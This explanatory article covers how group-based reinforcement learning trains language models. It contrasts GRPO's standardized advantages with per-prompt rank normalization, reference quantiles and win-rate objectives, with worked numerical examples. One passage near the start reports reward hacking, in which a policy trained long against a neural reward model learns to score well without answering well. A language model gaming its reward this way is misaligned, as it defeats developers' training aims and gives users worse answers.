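# How ranking rewards within each prompt changes what a language model learns

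## How a language model is trained on scored groups of responses

In reinforcement learning on groups of responses, a language model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Per-prompt rank normalization changes the rewards before the optimizer uses them. It replaces each reward with a fixed function of the answer's rank among the answers to that prompt, so the best of eight answers gets the same value whether its score was slightly or much higher than the others.

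### Prompts, responses and rewards

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text the model writes back. The model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(y | x), which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-shot decision in which the policy produces a complete response and receives one reward, r(x, y).

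For some prompts, a program can compute the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI used a rule to compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler to run generated code against test cases. It did not use neural models to score reasoning problems, because it had observed that a model trained for a long time against such a scorer learns to score well without answering well, a failure known as reward hacking.

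No program can check whether a summary is good or a piece of advice is helpful, so developers score these responses with a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. DeepSeek-AI trained one for general prompts on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek-AI used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

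### Fitting a reward model to choices

Reward models usually learn from comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example Liu and colleagues give from a public dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such facts can change. The user prefers the second answer, and that choice is one data point.

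The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns scores into predicted choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs of a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

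Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method at scale in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels were noisy, with two labelers agreeing on a pair about 73% of the time. Reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers who were not in their training data.

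Now add a constant c(x) to every score for one prompt. The difference between any two responses to that prompt stays the same, because c(x) cancels:

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons do not set a common zero, so a 7 on one prompt and a 4 on another do not show which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average, but this moved every score by the same amount and left the offsets between prompts unchanged.

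Comparison data in principle constrain how far apart the scores for a prompt are, but they don't determine where zero lies. Doubling every difference between scores changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the loss. Under the formula, a gap of 1 between two responses means that the log odds of a person choosing the higher-scoring one are 1.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the scores of six reward models drift from prompt to prompt, using the share of score variance that lies between prompts. Three of the models were trained on comparisons and three on numerical ratings. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the shares ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, while the share for human ratings of responses to the same prompts was about zero.

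The prompt-level part of a score can carry useful information. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings vary between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of responses from the whole pool, then repeated the selection after subtracting a prompt-specific average from every score. The selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and a model trained only on comparisons had the largest drop. Training on comparisons doesn't require a model to learn how scores should differ between prompts, but it probably learns something about this anyway because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Whether this information can also help in training a policy depends on how the update uses it.

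### The objective and the role of beta

The standard goal is high reward without straying too far from a starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and because without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

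This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues made the basis of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often when β = 1 and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. The differences between scores therefore matter a great deal to this optimum. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, because the constant multiplies every term by the same factor and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. *Direct Preference Optimization*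 states as a lemma that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 for *DeepSeek-R1* and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only how far the policy moved after each replacement. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the policy and the reference policy would not fit together in the memory of the two available graphics processors.

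### The policy gradient and the advantage

No one can list every possible response, so training approaches the optimum by sampling. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the direction that increases expected reward is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the policy's parameters. The second factor is the change in parameters that would make the sampled response *y* more probable. Training applies this change in proportion to the reward, and reverses it if the reward is negative.

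This formula gives very noisy updates when it uses raw scores. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses to a prompt, scoring 101 and 100. Whichever one it samples, the update pushes that response's probability up with a weight of about 100. These pushes cancel only over many samples, leaving the effect of the one-point difference. Subtracting 100.5 from both scores changes the weights to +0.5 and −0.5. Every sample then moves the policy toward the better response, either by making that response more likely or by making the worse one less likely.

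The subtracted number is a baseline, *b*(x), and the signed number that remains is the advantage. Any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all responses always sum to one, so raising every response with equal weight achieves nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

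A natural baseline is the average reward the policy earns on that prompt. Subtracting it also removes the reward model's free constant, so ranking isn't needed for that purpose. If every score for a prompt rises by 50, the average rises by 50 too, and the advantages don't change.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early systems trained on human feedback, estimates the baseline with a separate value network, typically about as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek-AI removed this network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. DeepSeek-AI was still using GRPO when it trained the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one for each domain such as mathematics or coding.

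### One GRPO step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates a group of G responses to each one. A reward model or an automatic check then scores every response. Shao and colleagues used G = 64, while *DeepSeek-R1* used G = 16 with 32 questions per step, for a total of 512 responses.

Next comes standardizing. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

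$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a group's four responses score 4, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Adding 50 to all four scores or multiplying them all by ten would not change the advantages.

The optimizer then changes the parameters to raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of responses with negative ones. Because it may take several small steps on the same batch, GRPO borrows a brake from PPO. Let ρ be the probability of a response under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when it was sampled. (Most implementations, including the original, compute this ratio token by token.) The quantity to maximize is

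$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20% likelier, and one with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less likely. If an update has carried a response in the wrong direction, the brake stays off and the gradient pulls it back. The ratio starts at exactly 1, so the clip has no effect on the first small step. Shao and colleagues took only one step per batch, which means that in their run it never acted at all.

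The KL penalty enters last. GRPO subtracts β times an estimate of the divergence directly from the quantity it maximizes:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

The estimate is zero when the two policies give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. When applied to language models, PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward instead. Keeping the penalty separate makes the advantages depend only on the scores, which matters for anyone who wants to change how scores become advantages. After the update, the new policy generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 such steps for its first reasoning model, whose accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

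Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does so in one stage of training an agent that searches for information, where the grading is noisy. Standardizing discards the overall size of the differences within a group, even without ranking. If only one of 16 responses succeeds, its standardized advantage is 3.75 whether it beat the failures by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit. A small grading error can then count as much as a real solution.

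Standardizing preserves the relative spacing between scores. If the top score in the group of four changes from 4 to 1.1, the scores become 1.1, 1, 0 and −1. Their order is the same as before, but the advantages are now 0.97, 0.85, −0.32 and −1.50. The second-best response, which previously had an advantage of zero, is now reinforced almost as strongly as the best. GRPO therefore depends on the reward model to score accurately whether the best response is ahead by 3 points or by 0.1.

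Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that this trust is misplaced when the rewards come from a model trained on comparisons, because such a model is better at judging which of two responses is superior than by how much. Their alternative uses only the order of the scores, so it gives both groups of four the same advantages. However, the Bradley-Terry loss does constrain the gaps between scores, and the optimal policy under the KL penalty depends on those gaps exponentially, so discarding them does change the training signal.

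## What rank normalization does to a group of scores

Choi and colleagues sort a group's responses by reward and give them evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. If ρ(i) is the position of response *i*, with 1 for the best and G for the worst, the formula is

$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i)-1\big)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight responses, the advantages at neighboring ranks differ by 4/7, so they are always 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The scores only determine which response gets which number. The limits of 2 and −2 correspond to two standard deviations on the standardized scale.

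Other versions of rank normalization use a different fixed function of position. A method that sorts rewards but still uses their sizes is not rank normalization. For example, *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards, then multiplies each one by a weight that depends on its place, to train for goals such as a better average over the worst fifth of outcomes. Doubling every reward doubles the advantages in *OrderGrad*, while rank-normalized advantages stay the same.

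Counting wins and losses gives the same numbers. Compare a response with each of the other G − 1 responses in its group, and

$$A_i = \frac{2\,(\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i)}{G-1}$$

The second-best response of eight has six wins and one loss, which gives 2 × 5/7 = 1.43.

Several published rules differ from this one only in the range of values they assign. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses (G − ρ)/(G − 1), which runs from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. Once centered, these values are a quarter of Choi and colleagues' advantages. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to −1, so its values are half of Choi and colleagues' advantages. This method has no reward model and instead scores each response by how small a gradient it produces in the policy. It ranks these scores because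 their size varies widely between prompts.

Some rules space the positions unevenly. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converts positions into quantiles of the normal distribution. In a group of eight, the top four responses get 1.53, 0.89, 0.49 and 0.16, so the gap between first and second place is about twice the gap between third and fourth. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) includes the same rule, with an adjustable scale, but only as a baseline for a method that preserves the sizes of the gaps between the original scores.

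### Five responses under both rules

Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference with five responses to one prompt:

| Reward | Standardized advantage | Ranked advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 0.0 | −0.26 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| −1.0 | −0.92 | −2 |

(Their standard deviation divides the sum of squares by G − 1. Dividing by G would make every standardized advantage about 12% larger.)

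The response that scored 0.1 is the second best of the five, but standardizing the scores makes the model less likely to produce it. As *GRRM* (2026) points out, GRPO reinforces a response only if it scores above the group average. The score of 3.0 raises the average to 0.4, above the other four scores. Ranking compares each response with the median, which is 0.0 here, so the response that scored 0.1 gets a positive advantage.

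A trainer can change the baseline without ranking the scores. Subtracting the median from the five rewards gives 3.0, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −1.0, which makes the second-best response's advantage positive and preserves the gaps between rewards. *GAPO* describes a similar method for training models to edit code. For each prompt, the method finds the range of scores with the highest signal-to-noise ratio and replaces the group mean with the median of that range. On tasks like those used in training, it improved exact-match accuracy by up to 4.35 points over GRPO and a GRPO variant across nine models. Some of the benefit attributed to ranks might therefore come from using a baseline that one extreme score cannot move.

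Ranking also changes the spacing between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that scores two responses 0.1 and 0.0 predicts that a person would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time, and for scores of 3.0 and 0.1 it predicts 95%. Both pairs are one position apart, so their ranked advantages differ by 1, while their standardized advantages differ by 0.07 and 1.91. If the scores near zero are in the wrong order because of noise, ranking turns that noise into advantages between 1 and −1. But ranking also limits the influence of the 3.0 if that score is the mistake, because the top response accounts for a third of the total absolute size of the five advantages, compared with half under standardizing.

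That protection depends on the size of the group. Chen and colleagues show that standardizing a group of G responses can give one outlier an advantage of √(G − 1) when all the others have the same score. This is 2.65 for a group of eight and 15.97 for a group of 256. In a group of five or fewer, √(G − 1) is at most 2, so Choi and colleagues' rule never reduces the best response's advantage and only gives more weight to the other responses. Their bound of 2 is more useful for large groups, though they estimate that without extreme outliers, the largest standardized advantage grows only as fast as the square root of log G.

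### Changes to the scores that leave the advantages alone

The three rules differ in which changes to a prompt's scores affect the advantages:

| Change to every score for one prompt | Centering | Standardizing | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 50 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply by 10 | Advantages grow tenfold | No effect | No effect |
| Apply any other increasing function, such as the exponential | Advantages change | Advantages change | No effect |

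Ranking and standardizing differ only in the last row. Standardizing within each group gives every group the same mean and variance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their first proposition. It therefore removes differences in variance between tasks, which centering leaves in place. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list those differences among the problems that survive "affine" rules (those that only shift and rescale the rewards). Standardizing preserves the shape of each group's distribution, including any long tail or cluster of nearly equal scores.

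Taking the exponential of each reward in the group of five shows this. The order stays the same, so the ranked advantages are still 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, but the standardized advantages become 1.79, −0.42, −0.43, −0.44 and −0.50. The worst response, which had stood well apart from the middle three, now gets almost the same standardized advantage as them. Bradley-Terry training penalizes such distortions, but the fit is never perfect. A trainer who doubts that gaps of the same size mean the same thing at the top and bottom of a reward model's scale has a reason to rank.

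Ranking, like standardizing, ignores the overall size of the differences between scores. Eight responses that score between 7.00 and 7.01 get the same set of ranked advantages as eight that score between 2 and 9. Choi and colleagues count this as a strength because it amplifies "small but reliable ordinal differences". That benefit depends on the differences being reliable, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.01 corresponds to only a 50.25% chance of being preferred.

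*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. With a reward model trained on comparisons, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's responses. On mathematics problems marked right or wrong, it made little difference. This raises a concern about ranking, which Choi and colleagues recommend for comparison-trained reward models. A trainer who uses GRPO can drop the division, but ranking always spreads scores uniformly, so a trainer who uses ranks has no equivalent option. The experiment did not test ranks, however, and they might still do better than standardized scores under the same noise.

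### Which responses a response is ranked against

All the ranks so far are group ranks, which compare a response with others that the current policy has just written, so they change as the policy changes. In Choi and colleagues' example, the response that scored 0.1 ranks second of five and has an advantage of 1. If a later policy writes the same response alongside four others that score between 0.5 and 3, the response ranks last and its advantage is −2. The average advantage in a group is always zero, so group ranks cannot show whether the policy has improved on a prompt.

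A response's reference quantile is the share of a fixed reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. Suppose a trainer samples 100 responses from the reference policy before training, and 60 of them score 0.1 or less. A response that scores 0.1 then has a reference quantile of 0.60 at every stage of training. Like a group rank, the quantile does not change when an increasing function is applied to all the scores for a prompt, provided that the same reward model scores the reference responses and the response being ranked. But the quantile depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the rest of the group, so a trainer can use it as an ordinary reward and center or standardize it in the usual way.

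A fixed set of stored responses can no longer distinguish between new ones if the policy improves enough. Once every new response beats all 100 stored ones, every quantile is 1 and centering reduces every advantage to zero. Group ranks for the same responses would still range from 2 to −2.

Anchor responses also provide a fixed comparison. In *RRC* (2026), a language model judge compares each new response with a small stored set of anchors, and the reward is proportional to the number of anchors the response beats. The method needs no numerical scores. With four anchors, only five rewards are possible, so some responses in a group of eight must receive equal rewards.

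### The size of the update

Replacing standardized advantages with Choi and colleagues' ranks also makes the advantages larger overall. The positions 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12, and each position is worth 4/(G − 1). Since the advantages average zero, their mean square is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \left(\frac{4}{G-1}\right)^2 \frac{G^2-1}{12} = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

For a group of eight, rank-normalized advantages have a mean square of 1.71. Standardized advantages have a mean square of exactly 1 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the group size, G. The difference is largest in small groups, since the mean square of the rank-normalized advantages falls from 4 for a group of two to 1.38 for a group of 64. It never falls below 4/3.

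A gradient computed from sampled responses has an average part and a random part. Choi and colleagues show that the expected squared length of the random part is proportional to the mean squared advantage, if GRPO's clipping is left out and the random parts from different responses are uncorrelated. At the same learning rate, rank normalization then makes the random part 31% longer for a group of eight than it would be with standardization, since √1.71 = 1.31. They argue that larger gradients also explain why their policy moved away from the reference policy faster than GRPO's did.

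This complicates the comparison by Choi and colleagues, who used the same learning rate for both methods. If the ranked policy improves in fewer steps, that may be partly because its steps are bigger. They assume that the optimizer adds a multiple of the gradient to the parameters. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and this cancels most of the effect of making every advantage larger by the same factor. But it doesn't cancel the effect on the KL penalty, which GRPO subtracts separately, so making the advantages 1.31 times as large has roughly the same effect as reducing β by a quarter.

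The choice of units matters for the same reason. These are the values for a group of eight with no ties:

| Advantages | Best response | Worst response | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks from 2 to −2 | 2 | −2 | 1.31 |
| Ranks from 1 to −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.65 |
| Ranks from 1 to 0, centered | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| Any of these, then standardized | 1.53 | −1.53 | 1 |

The same ordering can produce advantages that differ in size by a factor of four. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by standardizing after they rank, which makes the original units irrelevant and the mean square equal to GRPO's. Niu and colleagues treat dividing by the standard deviation as optional. Standardizing after ranking is cleaner for an experiment, because any remaining difference from GRPO must come from the order and spacing of the advantages.

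### Responses with equal scores

The formula from 2 to −2 assumes that every response has its own position, and Choi and colleagues give no rule for equal scores. Ties can occur even when a reward model outputs decimals. The average rewards in their summarization runs rise above 20, and in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, numbers between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125. A reward model that outputs scores in that format would regularly produce ties. When a program or a judge marks answers only as right or wrong, most responses in a group are tied.

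A sorting routine without a tie rule still puts tied responses in some order, often the order in which they were generated. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, one gets 2 and another gets −2 even though their rewards are equal. If seven are correct, the wrong one gets −2 and the correct ones get scores from 2 down to −1.43, so training makes the three correct responses with negative scores less likely.

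Breaking ties at random is fair on average, because a tied response's expected advantage is the average over the positions it might occupy. But it adds noise to every update. With four right answers and four wrong ones, 24% of the mean squared advantage comes from the arbitrary order within each set. With eight right answers, all of it does. (An arbitrary order is harmless in *OrderGrad*. Parmas and colleagues multiply the weights by the rewards themselves, and tied rewards end up with equal advantages whichever comes first.)

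Midranks remove this noise by giving each tied response the average of the positions that the tied responses occupy. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) does the same by counting each tie as half a win, to avoid an arbitrary order when a judge rates several responses equally good. If one of four responses is best, two tie for the middle and one is worst, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The formula based on wins minus losses also gives midranks, since a tie counts as neither a win nor a loss.

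For answers marked right or wrong, midranks turn out to add nothing to centering. Suppose K of the G answers are right. They occupy positions 1 to K, whose average is (K + 1)/2. The wrong answers occupy positions K + 1 to G, whose average is (G + K + 1)/2. The difference is G/2 whatever K is. Putting these averages into the formula gives

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{2(G-K)}{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{2K}{G-1}$$

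If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the centered rewards are (G − K)/G and −K/G. Multiplying them by 2G/(G − 1) gives exactly the advantages above. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 2.29 however many answers are right. Ranking therefore only rescales the centered rewards, because two possible scores have a single gap between them and no relative spacing to change. Ranking and then standardizing gives exactly the advantages GRPO would compute from the original rewards, so it is redundant too. Comparing ranks with GRPO on tasks scored this way would test whether to divide by the standard deviation, which affects how much weight a prompt gets at different success rates.

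The equivalence depends on even spacing. With normal quantiles, the gap between right and wrong answers varies with K, and averaging tied positions before taking the quantile gives a different result from averaging their quantiles. Suppose one of eight answers is right. Its advantage is 1.53 either way. Averaging the quantiles of the seven tied positions gives each wrong answer −0.22, and the eight advantages sum to zero. Taking the quantile of their average position gives each wrong answer −0.16, and the sum is positive, which slightly raises the probability of whatever the policy sampled. Chen and colleagues describe the first calculation in their main text and the second in their appendix, where they note that the advantages need not average zero.

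The remaining option is to break ties with a second score, which changes what the policy learns. Niu and colleagues do this to get a training signal from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because late in training fewer than 40% of their prompts still produced both right and wrong answers. They rank correct answers above wrong ones, then rank shorter correct answers above longer ones in coarse bands of length, and break any remaining ties with a reward model's ordering. Eight correct answers, which would all get zero advantage under centering and midranks, instead get a full range of advantages, and training makes half of them less likely. In a group of eight wrong answers, the one the reward model scores highest gets a positive advantage. Niu and colleagues therefore limit how negative a correct answer's advantage can be and how positive a wrong answer's can be.

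Jia and colleagues use ranks only to compare correct responses with one another. They train a model to answer questions about images, and some of its responses give the right answer after reasoning that contradicts it. In one, the reasoning leads to −11, but the final answer is 10, which is correct. A judge ranks the correct responses by the quality of their reasoning, and the researchers add the centered rank, between −0.5 and 0.5, to a reward of 1 for correctness. Every correct response therefore earns at least 0.5, while wrong answers get 0. A correct response can still have a negative advantage if its reasoning ranks low. The centered ranks add up to zero, so a group of eight with K correct answers has an average reward of K/8, and a response that earns 0.5 is below average once five or more are correct.

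## The objective behind ranked rewards is a win rate

The rules so far turn one group of scores into advantages. Averaging over all the groups in which a response might appear shows what policy those advantages lead to. Each version of rank normalization leads to a policy with a high win rate, meaning that its responses usually score higher than a comparison policy's responses to the same prompt. Group ranks compare the policy with itself, while reference quantiles compare it with a fixed policy.

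### Group ranks and the current policy

Let F(y) be the share of the current policy's responses to a prompt that score lower than y, counting ties as half. The other G − 1 responses in y's group are independent draws from the same policy, so y beats each one with probability F(y) and loses to it with probability 1 − F(y). Its wins minus its losses therefore average (G − 1)(2F(y) − 1), and the formula that Choi and colleagues use turns this into

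$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = 2\,(2F(y)-1) = 4\left(F(y)-\tfrac12\right)$$

The group size cancels, so a larger group gives a less noisy estimate of the same quantity. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves this for comparisons labeled +1, 0 or −1, a labeling that makes every advantage half as large. *ArenaRL* (2026) converts ranks to rewards between 0 and 1 and then standardizes them. Without ties, standardizing divides by a constant that depends only on the group size, so the expected update has the same direction.

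Putting the expected advantage into the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[4\left(F(y)-\tfrac12\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] = 4\,\nabla_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta'}}\big[F(y)\big]\Big|_{\theta'=\theta}$$

The ½ is a baseline, so it drops out. The expectation on the right is the win rate of a policy with parameters θ′ over the current policy. Each step therefore moves the parameters in the direction that most increases the win rate against a frozen copy of the policy. The next step uses a new copy.

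Suppose a policy produces the worst, middle and best of three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These responses beat 25%, 65% and 90% of the policy's responses, so their expected advantages are −1, 0.6 and 1.6. An update changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The new policy has a win rate of 56.5% over the old one, but its win rate over itself is 50%, like every policy's. The same three responses beat only 20%, 55% and 85% of the new policy's responses.

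The average ranked reward therefore never changes. Choi and colleagues instead track progress by measuring the average raw reward and by having a language model judge the ranked policy's responses against those of a policy trained with GRPO.

Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it would not be enough either, because a checkpoint can beat the previous one and still lose to an earlier one. For example, three policies might each produce three equally likely scores: 2, 4 and 9 for policy A, 1, 6 and 8 for policy B, and 3, 5 and 7 for policy C. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible pairings. To measure progress, a trainer needs either a fixed opponent or the scores themselves.

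### Reference quantiles and a fixed opponent

The win rate against a fixed opponent is an objective that stays the same throughout training. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proposed maximizing the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty. Its method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), fits the policy directly to recorded human choices, without a reward model.

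Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, apply the same objective to a reward model's scores. They define the calibrated reward of a response as its chance of beating a response *z* from the reference policy:

$$q(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)>r(x,z)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)=r(x,z)\}\Big]$$

This is the reference quantile, except that ties count as half. They prove three properties of it:

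- **Order.** If one response scores at least as high as another, its quantile is at least as high, because it beats everything the other one beats.
- **Invariance.** Strictly increasing functions of a prompt's scores leave the quantiles unchanged, just as they leave group ranks unchanged.
- **Uniformity.** If no two responses tie, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, 30% of those responses have quantiles of 0.3 or less, and likewise for any other share.

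Averaging q over the responses of a policy π gives the win rate of π over the reference policy. A trainer who uses q as the reward in the standard objective is therefore maximizing that win rate, minus the KL penalty. The optimal policy follows from the general solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The treatment of ties matters when a program marks answers right or wrong. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If ties count as half, a right answer gets a quantile of 0.85 and a wrong one gets 0.35. If ties count in full, they get 1 and 0.7. The gap between right and wrong answers is 0.5 at every success rate when ties count as half. When ties count in full, the gap equals the success rate, so it is close to zero on hard questions.

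### An exact normalizing constant

The constant Z(x) in the full formula for the optimal policy is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and rare high scores dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, 2025) calculate that if scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z(x) takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. Direct Preference Optimization avoids estimating Z(x) by using the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, where Z(x) cancels.

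Matrenok and colleagues observe that Z(x) depends only on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed, and quantiles have a known distribution. Since they are uniform,

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

for every prompt, reward model and reference policy. With Z known, the optimal probability of a single response is also known:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = q(x,y) - \beta\log Z$$

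Their method, QRPO, replaces π* with the policy being trained and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. It doesn't need pairs or groups of responses, and the responses can come from any source, including an existing dataset. The constant holds only when scores rarely tie, so Matrenok and colleagues derive separate formulas for rewards with only a few possible values.

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β log Z is 0.77, so a response is more likely under the optimal policy than under the reference policy only if its quantile is above 0.77. A response at quantile 0.95 becomes six times as likely, and one at the median becomes a fifteenth as likely. With β = 0.01, only the top 5% of the reference policy's responses become more likely, and with β = 0.001, only the top 1%.

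Ranked rewards give β a meaning that it lacks with raw scores. For small β, the optimal policy's win rate over the reference policy is about 1 − β, or 90% when β = 0.1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is the same on every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues describe the result as roughly equivalent to sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference policy and keeping the best, which is the best of eleven when β = 0.1.

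### Scores as log odds, and what counts as a win

Ordinary training on raw scores also maximizes a kind of win rate. In the Bradley-Terry model, r(y) − r(z) is the log odds that a person prefers y to z. Averaging this difference over responses z from a fixed policy gives r(y) minus a constant. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that maximizing the average reward means maximizing the average log odds of being preferred. IPO replaces the log odds with the probability of being preferred.

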